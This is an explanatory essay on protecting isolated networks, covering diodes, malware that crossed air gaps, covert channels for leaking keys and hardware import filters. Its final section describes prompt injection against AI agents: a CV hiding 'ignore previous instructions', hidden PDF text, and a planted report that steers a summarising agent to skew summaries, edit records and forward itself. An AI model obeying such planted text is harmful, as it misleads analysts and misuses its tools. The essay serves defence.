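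Between May 2022 and March 2024 the group repeatedly attacked a government organisation in an EU country with a new set of tools. These took files from USB drives, shared them among infected computers and sent them out through Outlook and Google Drive. ESET noted that one of the tools, which spread malware by USB, could reach isolated systems but was not built specifically for that, so the embassy case is better evidence that malware crossed into an isolated network.

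A one-way import route would have stopped this scheme at step 3. GoldenJackal could perhaps have hidden GoldenDealer in a file that embassy staff wanted, and later hidden more programs in other files. But it would not have known which machine it had reached or what was on it, and it could not have copied the documents out.

The evidence on Ramsay, another malware family that emerged in 2020, has the same gap. According to the account that the security writer Bruce Schneier reposted in *Ramsay Malware*, it collected Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder, and some versions attached copies of Ramsay to programs on removable drives. The post also reports that ESET could not identify how Ramsay's operators then got the files out.

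The technique is still in use. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign that it attributes with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes how the attack begins with a malicious shortcut file that opens a decoy, an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the Palestinian-Israeli conflict. The shortcut also starts a chain of programs, two of which handle removable drives.

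VIRUSTASK spreads the infection by hiding the files on a USB drive and putting shortcuts with the same names in their place. A user who tries to open a document from the drive on another computer infects that computer instead. THUMBSBD uses the drive to carry commands to infected computers and bring back the results. It stores the commands in a hidden folder disguised as the Windows recycle bin. Each command can include an identifier computed from one victim's hardware, so that only the intended machine runs it.

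Park does not name any isolated network that APT37 breached, so this is evidence of what the group has built and is trying to do. The basic method has hardly changed since GoldenJackal's tools from 2019. Both groups turned a user's own USB drive into a slow two-way link.

### What sabotage and espionage each need

An attacker may want to get code into an isolated network, send that code instructions later, and get information out. The cases differ in which of these the attack required.

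| Malware | Goal | Code goes in | Instructions follow | Information comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Sabotage | Required | Not required | Not required |
| agent.btz | Espionage | Required | Required | Required |
| About half of ESET's 17 | Espionage | Required | Not possible | Required |
| GoldenJackal's 2019 tools | Espionage | Required | Used | Required |
| APT37's drive tools | Espionage | Required | Used | Required |
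| SolarWinds back door | Espionage | Required | Required | Required |

Sabotage needs only a way into the high side, because the damage happens there. Espionage also needs a way out, because stolen information is useless to a spy until it reaches them. In the model of two machines and one fibre, the diode lets a saboteur's message reach the high computer but stops information from the high side reaching the low computer.

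A diode does not in principle block instructions to malware, because they travel in the same direction as the code. It does block the usual way of sending them, in which the malware calls out and waits for a reply. An attacker who can get one file imported may be able to get a second one imported that contains instructions. But the attacker loses feedback, so the diode makes sabotage harder to aim, even though it can't prevent it. Code that has to change a particular controller in a particular way, without anyone correcting it, requires detailed knowledge of the plant beforehand. Somebody must have obtained that knowledge by another route, perhaps through earlier spying. Code that erases every disk it finds requires much less knowledge of the plant.

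### Has anything come through a diode?

None of the 17 malware frameworks ESET studied came through a diode, and neither did the tools that GoldenJackal and APT37 used later. This isn't good evidence that nobody has attacked through one.

Public knowledge of attacks on isolated networks is limited and comes late. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers send no such reports. ESET found that several of the 17 frameworks had been active for many years before anyone exposed them. Three are known only from Vault 7, a leaked collection of documents that describes them as operating between 2013 and 2016, and ESET had no samples of them.

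Public evidence of malware crossing a diode is especially hard to find, since armed forces and intelligence agencies are among the main users of diodes. The Pentagon took nearly two years to acknowledge agent.btz, and did so while making the case for a new cyber strategy. An agency that found malware in data imported through a diode would have good reasons to keep quiet. It might also be the only party to know, because the malware could not send traffic back through the diode for researchers watching the Internet to see.

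Another, more ordinary explanation for the lack of cases is that most of the known attackers were spies, and a USB drive that goes back and forth is much more useful to a spy than a link that only goes in. Their choice of drives is consistent with diodes protecting secrecy, but it is little evidence of how well a diode would protect its owner against someone who wanted to cause damage and did not need a reply. The NSA's analysts found agent.btz because it kept trying to contact its operators, and a program that did not need to do so would not have given them that signal.

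## Can corruption that gets in bring secrets out?

An inward diode would have kept GoldenJackal from copying documents out of the embassy only if the isolated computers had no other way to send data. Many protected networks do have one. The Australian Signals Directorate includes moving business files out of isolated systems, and passing messages between government and military systems, among the ordinary reasons for linking networks. It lists three "first-order" threats to such a network:

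- Somebody on the low side gets malicious content into the high side and damages its integrity or availability.
- Somebody on the high side lets data out to the low side, by accident or on purpose.
- Somebody on the low side sends in malware, and the malware leaks high-side data through the return path.

In the malware case, an attacker with no access to the high side breaks its integrity in order to break its confidentiality. The diode works correctly, but the malware enters in the permitted direction and the secrets leave over some other link.

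### A second diode, pointing out

Agencies that need traffic both ways usually install a cross-domain solution, an assured system that filters and controls data passing between networks with different levels of trust. The Directorate wants separate physical paths up and down. A common design uses one diode for import and another for export, each with its own filters. The import filters check mainly for malware, and the export filters check mainly for secrets.

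This is much better than one two-way cable, because an intruder cannot simply open a connection and get replies over it. But the hardware now guarantees only which path the data takes. In the model of two computers, the low computer's line gains a term:

- next low state = f(low state, low input, export)

The export depends on the high state, so the proof of noninterference no longer applies. Now what leaves depends on the export filters, which are software, and on the high-side computers that prepare the exports.

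Malware on one of those computers could leak secrets in several ways. The simplest is to queue a secret file under a lower classification. For fixed-format messages, the Directorate recommends a dedicated classification field, which the filter compares with what the destination may hold. This check catches honest mistakes, but malware can get past it because the corrupted computer fills in the field. A person who reviews each release would probably notice a war plan marked Unclassified, but would be much less likely to notice something hidden in a genuine, unclassified report.

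Secrets can leave through connections that don't look like exports. A "browse-down" system shows a low-side desktop on a high-side computer, so the user's keystrokes must travel down to the low side. Malware on the high-side computer could send secrets the same way by generating its own keystrokes. The Directorate also warns about cascaded connections, where a secret spills into a second network and leaves through one of that network's own links.

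### One bit per message

Suppose an implant controls the computer from which an office sends 100 messages a day to the low side. Staff write the messages themselves, and all of them are properly unclassified. The implant changes only the date format in each message, using "5 May" to signal 0 and "May 5" to signal 1. An accomplice who can read the messages on the low side records which form each one uses. At one bit per message, the implant can send out a 256-bit encryption key by the third day.

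A key is the obvious thing to steal this way because it is small and may decrypt a lot of traffic that the attacker has already recorded. A 10-megabyte file would need 80 million messages, which would take more than 2,000 years at this rate.

An implant that controls the order in which messages leave may not need to alter them. It can send *n* different messages in *n*! orders, so its choice of order can carry log₂ *n*! bits. Since 58! is larger than 2²⁵⁶, 58 messages are enough to carry the 256-bit key. The accomplice only needs an agreed way of ranking the messages, such as alphabetical order.

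A filter can remove any particular hidden signal. The Directorate recommends converting files into a standard format, which changes a file's binary content but keeps its information. A converter that rewrote every date in one style would erase the signal in the example, along with anything hidden in the file's metadata. The implant could then signal by choosing between "about 40" and "roughly 40", or by adjusting the last digit of a measurement. A filter that erased those signals too would start to damage the reports.

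That is roughly why the Directorate says a cross-domain solution "can only reduce the bandwidth" of hidden channels. It considers the ways to hide data inside valid data effectively unlimited, and doubts that any system handling complex file types can eliminate the risk. Searching for forbidden words won't stop a deliberate leak. Human reviewers are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and they can get worse as the material gets longer or arrives more often.

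The amount leaked is the number of hidden bits per message times the number of messages sent before someone finds the implant. Simple formats and strict filters reduce the bits per message, and volume limits reduce the number of messages. Changing the key daily is of limited help, because the implant can keep a copy of the old key and continue sending it. The attacker also doesn't need the whole key. With 200 of its 256 bits, a well-equipped attacker could find the other 56 by trying every combination.

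### A return path that carries only acknowledgements

A return path can leak secrets even if it carries no documents. The Network Pump, designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, is an example, and it comes with a calculation of how much can leak.

In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993), Kang and Moskowitz put a trusted device with a buffer, the Pump, between the low and high sides. It gives the low side the acknowledgements that a diode blocks. If the high side sent them directly, malware there could signal to the low side by varying how quickly it replied. Instead, the Pump stores each message from the low side and acknowledges it immediately, then delivers it to the high side separately and collects that side's acknowledgement itself.

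As long as the buffer has room, the high side's timing has no effect on the low side. But a program on each side, working together, can fill it:

1. The high program stops accepting messages while the low program keeps sending, until the buffer is full.
2. The low program sends one more message. The Pump cannot acknowledge it until the high program takes a message out and makes room.
3. The high program waits a time *T* to signal 0, or 2*T* to signal 1, and then takes one.
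4. The low program reads the bit from the delay. Its new message has filled the buffer again, so the two can repeat this indefinitely.

Let N(*k*) be the number of different signals that fit into time *k*. Each signal ends in a delay of either *T* or 2*T*, so N(*k*) = N(*k* − *T*) + N(*k* − 2*T*). This grows like the Fibonacci numbers and gives a capacity of about 0.69/*T* bits per tick of the system's clock. Using more than two delays raises the capacity towards 1/*T*. *T* can't be shorter than the fixed time an acknowledgement takes, which Kang and Moskowitz call O, so they put the worst case at 1/O.

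The Pump counters this by adding a random delay to every acknowledgement. It keeps a moving average of how long the high side took over its recent messages, and sets the average random delay so that the low side waits about as long. This barely slows honest use, because the low side can't usefully send faster than the high side accepts. If the high program stalls to fill the buffer, the average rises and the Pump slows the low program down, so the buffer fills slowly and every later signal takes longer too. The random delays have no upper limit, because otherwise the high program could wait until after the limit, and the low program would know that the wait was deliberate.

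With these delays, the worst-case bound falls to 1/(*n*O), where *n* is the number of messages the buffer holds. If an acknowledgement takes a millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the bound drops from 1,000 bits per second to 10, and the minimum time to leak a 256-bit key rises from a quarter of a second to 26 seconds. That is still not much protection for a key, although a real attacker would leak data more slowly than the bound allows.

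Kang and Moskowitz did not fully prove the bound. They considered several strategies for the malware, and for one of them, signalling only by shifting the moving average, they wrote that a full analysis was complicated and that they "feel" the bound holds. The laboratory later built the Pump, and *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, 2005) reviews more than ten years of work on it, including trouble with manufacturing and certification.

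Timing channels also work on ordinary networks. *Network Covert Timing Channels*, a set of conference slides, reports 16.67 bits per second with 2% errors for a channel that Cabuk, Brodley and Shields described in 2004. Sending a 256-bit key at that speed would take about 15 seconds, with perhaps five bits wrong. The slides also claim a design five times faster, and another whose timing no practical test can distinguish from a simple model of normal traffic, which would leave little for a monitor looking for odd timing to detect.

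### Sound, light and radio

Malware can also send data out without a network link, for example through a speaker, a blinking indicator light or the radio noise that computers give off. A diode does not block these channels. They need a receiver nearby, such as a compromised phone in the same room, so the defences are mostly distance, shielding and rules about what people may bring in. Even a slow channel can leak a key, since at one bit per second a 256-bit key would get out in a little over four minutes.

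### Releases that an attacker cannot steer

Any network that deliberately exports something makes an exception to the secrecy rule, so it would help to know which exceptions remain safe when part of the system is corrupt. Zdancewic and Myers (2001) introduced a condition for this in *Robust Declassification*. Declassification is robust if an attacker cannot influence what a system releases or whether it releases it. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, turned this condition into rules that a compiler can check.

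They illustrate it with a one-line program, in which *z* is secret and *y* is public:

- if *x* then *y* := declassify(*z*)

An attacker who can set *x* controls whether the program releases the secret in *z*, and one who can copy some other secret into *z* controls which secret it releases. If the attacker can do neither, the program still releases *z*, but only as its designer intended.

The formal definition applies to any two starting states of the system that differ only in their secrets. If the public output looks the same from both states under one attack, it must look the same from both under every other attack. An active attacker, who interferes, therefore learns no more than a passive one, who only watches.

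A password checker has to release a little information, because it reveals whether a guess was right. Malware that can run the checker on data of its choice could substitute some other secret for the password. Each guess would then reveal whether it matches that secret, which the designer never meant to release, even though the checker is working as designed.

To prevent this, Myers and colleagues allow declassification only if the data is trusted and everything that determined whether the program reached that point is trusted too. In the flow table's terms, a system may make an exception for secret, trusted data but may never release secret, untrusted data. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, a high-side program that has read an unchecked import is no longer trusted, so nothing it then produces may leave. An agency that applied both rules strictly and let such imports reach every machine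 could not export anything.

Some outside influence is legitimate, though. In another example from Myers and colleagues, customers buy information, and the seller doesn't mind which item they choose as long as they pay. Strict robustness rejects this program because the customer's choice determines what it releases. A partner agency that sends a question in through one diode and gets an answer back through the other is in a similar position. Myers and colleagues therefore let the programmer endorse particular inputs, and relax the guarantee only for those inputs.

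Neither the language in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) nor the earlier definitions, once they allow endorsement, can in general stop an attacker who influences the secret input from affecting how much comes out. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) gives the example of a sealed-bid auction. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but the rules let him submit "Alice's bid plus one" because the result stays as secret as hers. The auctioneer endorses both bids and opens them, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. Malware behind a diode is much like Bob's formula, because it can compute with secrets that its author can't read.

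Their fix allows an input to be endorsed only if its supplier could have read it. The auctioneer would have to label Bob's bid as readable by Bob, and the ordinary secrecy rule would then keep Alice's number out of it.

Cecchetti and colleagues also discuss an older program by Wittbold and Johnson. The program picks a random bit *x* and shows it to the high side. It then takes a bit *y* from the high side and sends the low side *x* ⊕ *y*, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The low side doesn't know *x*, so the output should reveal nothing about *y*. But malware on the high side knows *x*, so it can leak a bit *z* of a key by supplying *y* = *z* ⊕ *x*. The low side then receives *x* ⊕ *z* ⊕ *x*, which is *z*. Similarly, encryption that protects an export from eavesdroppers can still let malware pass secrets to an accomplice, if the malware can see the random bits before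 it chooses the message.

*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) restates these conditions and gives machine-checked proofs. If a program passes the paper's checks, an attacker who can read all public data and rewrite all untrusted data can achieve no more than a weaker attacker who interacts only with the program's declassifications and endorsements. Auditors can use those declassifications and endorsements as a short list of places to inspect.

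The guarantees have limits that matter for an export gateway. Myers and colleagues deliberately leave out timing. Their condition covers whether a release happens but not when, so a robust release could still carry a signal in its delay. Askarov and Myers point out that earlier versions count any program that never stops as robust, even if it leaks while running. Their framework covers such programs, including gateways, which run indefinitely. All of this work also assumes that the trusted code is still the code that somebody checked, so the theorems don't cover an implant that replaces the release program.

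### When the secrets stay in

If a network has no exits, its secrets stay in no matter how corrupt it becomes. This is hard to ensure, because every laptop, repaired disk and browse-down terminal is a possible exit, as well as the network cables. A small enclave that only receives data, such as NCSC's arrangement for studying suspicious logs, can plausibly meet this condition.

A network that exports data can keep a fairly strong guarantee of confidentiality if imports never reach the machines that prepare and release the exports. For example, analysts might read imported material in one area and write reports for release in another, with no electronic flow from the first to the second. A doctored document could still mislead an analyst into writing something false. But malware on her reading terminal would have no control over details of the report, such as date formats, that it could otherwise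 use to encode secrets.

If imports do reach those machines, the agency can only limit the leak. Kanniwadi and Myers give a simple case in which an attacker can read a variable that always equals 42, which is as safe as letting the attacker read nothing. Likewise, an export that never varies leaks nothing, but it is useless to its recipients. Malware on the high side can encode secrets in whatever variation the export allows. If a trusted device sends one message at noon every day, and the message can take only four forms, malware can leak at most two bits a day, so leaking a 256-bit key takes at least 128 days.

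## What must be checked before imported data can be trusted?

Limits on exports reduce what a corrupted network can leak, but they don't prevent changes to the data inside. To keep the high side trustworthy, an agency has to check what comes in. The integrity rule forbids untrusted files from entering a trusted network, so somebody has to endorse each one, which raises its trust label, before it can be imported.

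A diode cannot check whether imported data can be trusted. In its January 2026 guidance for industrial networks, NCSC points out that a diode "solely ensures data directionality" and lacks the other protections of a cross-domain solution.

### What an attacker can still send

An import system with only a diode accepts every possible message, and each added check reduces the set it accepts. An attacker who controls the low side can send any message that passes the checks, so endorsing imports is safe only if none of those messages would harm the high side.

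Suppose an agency imports only readings from 50 river gauges. Each message is a gauge number from 1 to 50 and a water level from 0 to 999 centimetres, so A has 50,000 members. The agency could test every one on the receiving program before installing it, which would take 50 seconds at 1,000 tests a second, though the program might still fail on some sequence of readings. A free-text message of 1,000 characters has about 10¹⁹⁷⁸ possible versions, which is too many to test.

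A virus scanner mostly looks for malware that somebody has already identified, or for behaviour like it, so new malware has a fair chance of getting through. The Australian Signals Directorate instead recommends blocking everything by default and passing only "known good" data that fits predefined rules. This can stop malware that nobody has seen before, but it requires an exact description of good data, which is easy to write for gauge readings and very hard for Word documents. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025) ties the level of risk to how much an agency can rely on its filters, in its discussion of limiting transfers by file type.

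### Why scanning behind the diode is not enough

To inspect a file, a scanner must first parse it, that is, work out its structure, such as which bytes are text and which are a picture. MITRE's *Formally Verified Parsers*, an entry in a catalogue of defences for embedded devices, warns that parsers frequently have flaws that malicious input can exploit. In a buffer overflow, for example, the file contains more data than the parser reserved space for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may let the attacker run code.

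If the scanner is on the high side, the attacker's file gets there before it has been checked. If the file exploits a flaw in the scanner and takes it over, the attacker can make the scanner report the file as clean.

The NCSC does not count a diode followed by software parsers on the trusted side as cross-domain protection. At a minimum, it expects hardware to verify the structure of untrusted content. The virus checkers that Stevens recommended in 1999 would not meet this standard on their own.

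### The import pipeline

Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that NCSC now describes cross-domain protection as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between networks. For a document, the pipeline could work like this:

1. Convert. A low-side program opens the document and writes its content in a much simpler form, such as plain text or a grid of pixels. Macros and scripts do not survive. This stops attacks on the software that the reader would have used to open the original.
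2. Send across. A one-way link carries the simple form to the edge of the high side. The attacker gets no replies, so they can't probe the machines behind the link or adjust an attack that fails.
3. Verify. A hardware circuit checks that the data has exactly the agreed form and discards anything else. This stops an attacker who has taken over the converter from sending malformed data to high-side software.
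4. Rebuild. A high-side program makes a new, usable file from the verified content. This stops any attack that depends on the exact layout of the original file.

The converter has to open hostile files with a complicated parser, so the agency should assume that one of those files will eventually compromise it. The converter therefore belongs on the low side, where the attacker may control machines anyway. The verifier limits what a compromised converter can do.

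The simple form matters because the circuit can check it completely. A grid of pixels, for example, could be sent as a width and a height, followed by three bytes of colour for each pixel. The circuit checks that the width and height are within limits and that exactly 3 × width × height bytes follow. Every byte value is a valid colour, so there is nothing else to check, and even a hijacked converter can get only a valid picture through to the high side.

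### Checking structure in hardware

Structured messages need a slightly more complex circuit. In the 2026 conference paper *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, Cliche, Brock and colleagues describe one they built for JSON, a text format that stores data as named values, often nested. They used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture.

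JSON has a formal grammar, a short set of rules for which symbols may follow which. Cliche and colleagues turned the grammar into tables that drive a pushdown automaton, a simple machine with a stack. The automaton typically adds an entry to the stack when a bracket opens and removes one when a bracket closes, so it can check the nesting. If a message breaks a rule, the circuit drops it and clears the memory that held it. Otherwise, the circuit copies the message into memory that the receiving side can read.

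Tests of the checker used JSON files of up to 1,472 bytes, nested up to 15 levels deep. Checking added at most 407 microseconds of delay and cut bandwidth by at most 28%, with throughput of up to 10 million bits per second. That seems acceptable for short messages. But the tests timed only valid messages, and there is no reported attempt to attack the checker, so the results are evidence about its speed rather than its security.

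Cliche and colleagues say that this filtering stops files whose contents don't match their extension and attacks that hide malicious data between valid fields. The filtering does not check whether the values make sense. NCSC recommends a schema, which lists the fields a message may contain and the values each may take. A schema for the river gauges would reject a level of 40,000 centimetres, which the JSON grammar accepts.

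NCSC also advises looking inside encoded content. If a field holds data in base64, a way of writing arbitrary bytes as ordinary text, a basic check confirms only that the text is valid base64. A better check decodes the text and checks the result. This makes checking more complicated, because each extra decoder is another parser that might have flaws.

Checks can also fail when two programs interpret the same message differently, which MITRE calls a parser differential. The JSON grammar lets a message use the same name twice, so a message could give a valve's position first as closed and then as open. If the checker uses the first value and the controller uses the last, the checker would approve the message as closing the valve, but the controller would open it. The rebuilding step prevents this if the new file contains only the values the checker used.

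MITRE's remedy is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a parser does what its specification requires. A software parser proven this way could be as reliable as a hardware circuit at deciding which messages are valid, but it usually runs on an operating system that the proof does not cover. A circuit that only compares symbols with a table has no operating system for an attacker to take over.

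Hardware can still contain mistakes. Cliche and colleagues generated their circuit from C++ source code, so an error in the source could end up in the chip. Their checker also has a passthrough mode that copies everything without checking it, and an agency would have to make sure nobody on either side could switch it on. The agency would also need to know what happens when the checker breaks, because the Directorate lists attackers who deliberately cause an "insecure failure condition" among the threats to these systems.

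### NCSC's 2026 guidance

NCSC announced new cross-domain guidance on 21 April 2026. Its introduction, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), describes cross domain as an approach to managing the risks in data flows, not as a single appliance between two networks that eliminates risk. The guidance is for any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from one. NCSC assumes attackers can develop or obtain exploits for unreported flaws and chain several attacks together.

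This assumption explains the emphasis on hardware and simple formats, since a filter can't look for an exploit its makers have never seen. According to Digital Watch, NCSC also cites supply-chain risks and the use of AI to find weaknesses.

The details of the official design are changing. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's briefing from late May, says six new design principles replace NCSC's older ones for new architectures, and NCSC has promised practical guidance and template patterns. Digital Watch reports that NCSC is phasing out its original patterns for importing and exporting data. The four steps above are a reasonable way to build a pipeline, but agencies should expect the official templates to differ.

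### What a signature proves

Software cannot go through the first step, because a program converted to plain text or pixels would no longer run. Agencies rely on digital signatures instead. The vendor signs a digest of the update with a private key that only the vendor should hold, and the high side uses the vendor's public key to check that the signature matches the file it received.

A match shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. In this case, A contains everything the vendor's key has ever signed, including updates with accidental bugs, updates that attackers doctored before signing, as at SolarWinds, and old versions with flaws that have since become public. An attacker on the low side could send one of those old versions with its valid signature, so the installer should also refuse any version older than the one it would replace.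 If somebody steals the key, A also includes anything the thief signs with it. The vendor can then revoke the key, but an isolated network cannot check for revocations online, so the notice has to come in through the diode too.

A program should verify the update's signature before anything unpacks the file, which is possible because computing a digest doesn't require parsing it. If the installer unpacks the file first, unverified data reaches a complicated parser on the high side, which NCSC warns against.

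### Three imports through the same checks

A network might import a signed software update, a PDF report, and a plain-text message from a partner agency. The message says that a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries, but the real limit is 20 tonnes.

| | Signed update | PDF report | False message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Impossible without breaking the program | Removes scripts, attachments and malformed fonts | Has nothing to remove |
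| Structure check | Confirms a well-formed package | Confirms a picture of the agreed size | Confirms permitted characters and length |
| Signature | Catches changes made after signing | Fails to match once conversion changes the file | Confirms who sent it |
| Can still get through | A back door added before signing | False statements, or data hidden in the pixels | The false statement |

The update is the hardest to judge by its content, because it is meant to run on the high side. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no general method can determine from a program's code whether it will ever do something harmful. An agency can watch the update run on a test machine, but the SolarWinds back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks, so a one-week trial might have missed it.

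Most of the trust therefore has to rest on the vendor. NCSC suggests asking how suppliers protect their development and maintenance environments. If the vendor shares its source code, others can build the program independently and compare the results, which could reveal code that attackers added during the build.

A PDF can carry scripts, attached files, fonts and compressed images, each of which needs its own parser. Converting the pages to pixels removes all of these elements. The remaining risk to computers is small, although an implant already on the high side could read instructions hidden in the pixel colours.

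Converting a PDF to pictures protects the reader's computer but weakens the reader's evidence about the author. If the report's author signed the PDF, the signature covers the original bytes and not the pictures, so the high side can no longer check who wrote it. A hijacked converter could change "no troops at the border" to "troops at the border" and send a valid picture. The agency could have the converter sign its output, but that would prove only that the converter produced it.

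The false message passes every check without any technical trick. A range limit might reject a claim that the bridge can carry 4,000 tonnes, but 40 is an ordinary figure. A valid signature would show that the message was signed with the partner agency's key, which doesn't help if somebody deceived the partner's officer or took over her computer. The high side can catch the error only by comparing the message with an independent source, such as an engineer's survey. Until then, the harm depends on whether a person or program acts on the message, including an AI model that text can steer directly.

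Confidence falls as formats become more complex because A gets harder to describe. The agency can test every possible message if the data are gauge readings. It can't do this for plain text or pixels, but the receiving program treats every character or pixel in much the same way, so a few tests and some reasoning about the code can justify considerable confidence. A PDF reader has many features that can interact, so it is hard to say what all the files it accepts might make it do. Accepted software can do almost anything its permissions allow.

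### Delay, lost features and late patches

These checks take time. The Australian Signals Directorate's security manual (2026) requires staff who import data by hand to scan it for malicious and active content, and to quarantine anything that fails until someone has reviewed it. An urgent file that the scanner wrongly rejects must therefore wait for a reviewer. The Directorate also lists extra cost, extra process and missed opportunities among the results of a badly implemented system.

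Conversion also removes features that people want. A spreadsheet converted to plain text loses its formulas, and a report converted to pixels loses its links and searchable text. Pixels take up much more space than text. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch has about 2.2 million pixels, or 6.5 megabytes before compression, while 3,000 characters of plain text take up about 3 kilobytes. At the 10 million bits per second that Cliche and colleagues reached with JSON, a 100-page report in uncompressed pixels would take nearly nine minutes to check, though a circuit for pixels could be simpler and probably faster.

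Late security patches are a more serious problem, because the checks can leave the network less safe. While an agency spends two weeks testing an update for a back door, the flaw that the update fixes stays open. NCSC calls it "self-established obsolescence" when an organisation chooses not to update a device and leaves it in a known vulnerable state. The problem may soon grow, since NCSC told organisations on 1 May 2026 to prepare for a wave of patches that will address decades of technical debt.

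On an isolated network, some patches can be delayed more safely than others. An attacker has to reach a flaw to use it, and if the network has no other connections, the main remote route is the import link. A flaw in the program that opens imported documents therefore needs an urgent patch, while a patch for a machine that never handles imported data can probably wait for longer testing. A good import pipeline also allows more time for patching. If every report arrives as pixels, an attacker can send only pictures and can't use a newly discovered flaw in PDF scripting.

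### The case for accepting the risk

An agency that imported nothing would avoid these problems, but its analysts would lack current information and its software would never get security fixes. Very strict checks could also backfire, because people who find the approved route too slow may go back to carrying thumb drives. The Pentagon's ban on these drives annoyed officers who relied on them. A drive bypasses the hardware checks and can carry documents back out, so an import link with imperfect checks can be safer than a nearly perfect one if people are more willing to use it.

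Someone must still decide how much risk to accept. For industrial networks, NCSC wants a written business case before any design work begins. It should explain why the connection is necessary, what could happen if it were compromised, how much risk is tolerable and which senior person owns that risk. The Directorate says an informed decision is possible only after a security assessment of the design and its controls.

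The Directorate also warns that accepting the risk of one system does not automatically mean accepting the risk of another, or of new uses of the same one. An agency that has approved a link for river-gauge readings has to decide again whether to accept the risk before anyone sends a spreadsheet over it.

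## What changes when an AI agent reads the imported data?

The false message about the bridge passed every check because, as text, it looks just like a true one. If a person reads it, somebody still has to believe it and send the lorries. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as search, email or a shell (a program that runs typed commands), to carry out a task. It can act on the message before any person has seen it. The attacker also no longer needs to make anyone believe a false fact, because an agent may follow a command written in plain English.

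### One stream of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Developers turn a model into an agent by putting ordinary software around it and running a loop:

1. The software assembles one long text from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and anything the agent has read so far.
2. The model continues the text. The continuation may be an answer, or it may be a request in an agreed format to use a tool, such as opening a file.
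3. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and returns to step 2.

An imported report therefore ends up in the same sequence as the instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material that a model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the NCSC published in December 2025. A recruiter's software asks a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then adds the CV to the prompt. One candidate has hidden an instruction in his CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview.

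David C, a technical director at NCSC, wrote the post because he kept meeting security professionals who took this for an old problem with a known fix. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types SQL into a form field, such as a name box, and a careless website pastes it into a command that the database runs. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command and the visitor's entry separately, so the database never interprets the entry as a command. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

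A language model has no separate place for imported data. Software can mark where the data begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too, and the model processes them like everything else. David C writes that there is "only ever 'next token'", and concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they did SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf.

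In practice, models don't treat all text alike. Developers train them to give priority to the user's instructions and to ignore apparent instructions in documents. Marking imported text also helps. David C recommends some of these measures, but says they only make an attack less likely to work, whereas a parameterised query makes SQL injection impossible. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways.

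### Why plain text stops being the safe format

Plain text is easy to trust in an import pipeline only because the program that displays it treats every character in much the same way. An AI agent's next action depends on what the text means, so every possible message might lead to a different action. No formal grammar can separate the dangerous messages from the safe ones, because a planted instruction uses the same letters and ordinary sentences as a report.

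Converting a document to plain text leaves a planted instruction intact and can even make it harder to notice. Suppose an attacker puts white text on the white page of a PDF. A person who opens the PDF won't see it, but a program that extracts the text will typically copy the hidden line with the rest. Converting the page to pixels would remove that line, but not an instruction in visible print, which a model that can read images would read like any other text.

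Biba counted running a file as reading it. When an AI agent reads a file, that can often amount to running it, because the agent may follow instructions in the text.

### An agent on a sealed network

Suppose an agency has a network that receives data through an inward diode and exports nothing, by cable or on disk. An AI agent on this network summarises 40 imported public reports each morning. It can search internal files, edit documents in a shared folder, send internal mail and keep notes for later tasks. One morning, one report contains a paragraph of instructions that an attacker wrote for any AI system that might process it. The report arrives as well-formed plain text, and the agent follows the instructions.

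At a minimum, the attacker can get a false summary, which is worse than a false report. A false report is one source out of 40, and an analyst who compares them may notice that it disagrees with the others. An agent that follows a planted instruction to leave out all weight limits also omits them when it summarizes the other 39 reports, including the engineer's survey that would have exposed the error. The analyst could still find the error by reading the originals, but the agent was supposed to save them that work.

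The paragraph could also instruct the agent to "correct" older assessments that disagree with the report. The agent has permission to edit the shared folder, so the system would log these as normal edits by an authorised account. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls this kind of failure "authority laundering", in which text that should serve only as evidence ends up selecting or approving an action. For example, a log from an automated software test may properly identify the file that failed, but it should not determine which tool runs next or whether a change is approved. Checking the format of the agent's request doesn't catch this, because the request can be well formed even when its contents come from an outsider's text.

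The agent's other tools can be misused in the same way. David C advises designers to assume that an injected agent is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to its tools. On the sealed network, those tools include internal mail. The agent could send the planted paragraph to a colleague whose own agent summarises her inbox and might have more access than the first. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats copied text as the attacker's text again whenever another agent reads it. The paragraph could spread like a worm wherever agents read each other's messages, without the program flaw or careless click that a worm normally needs.

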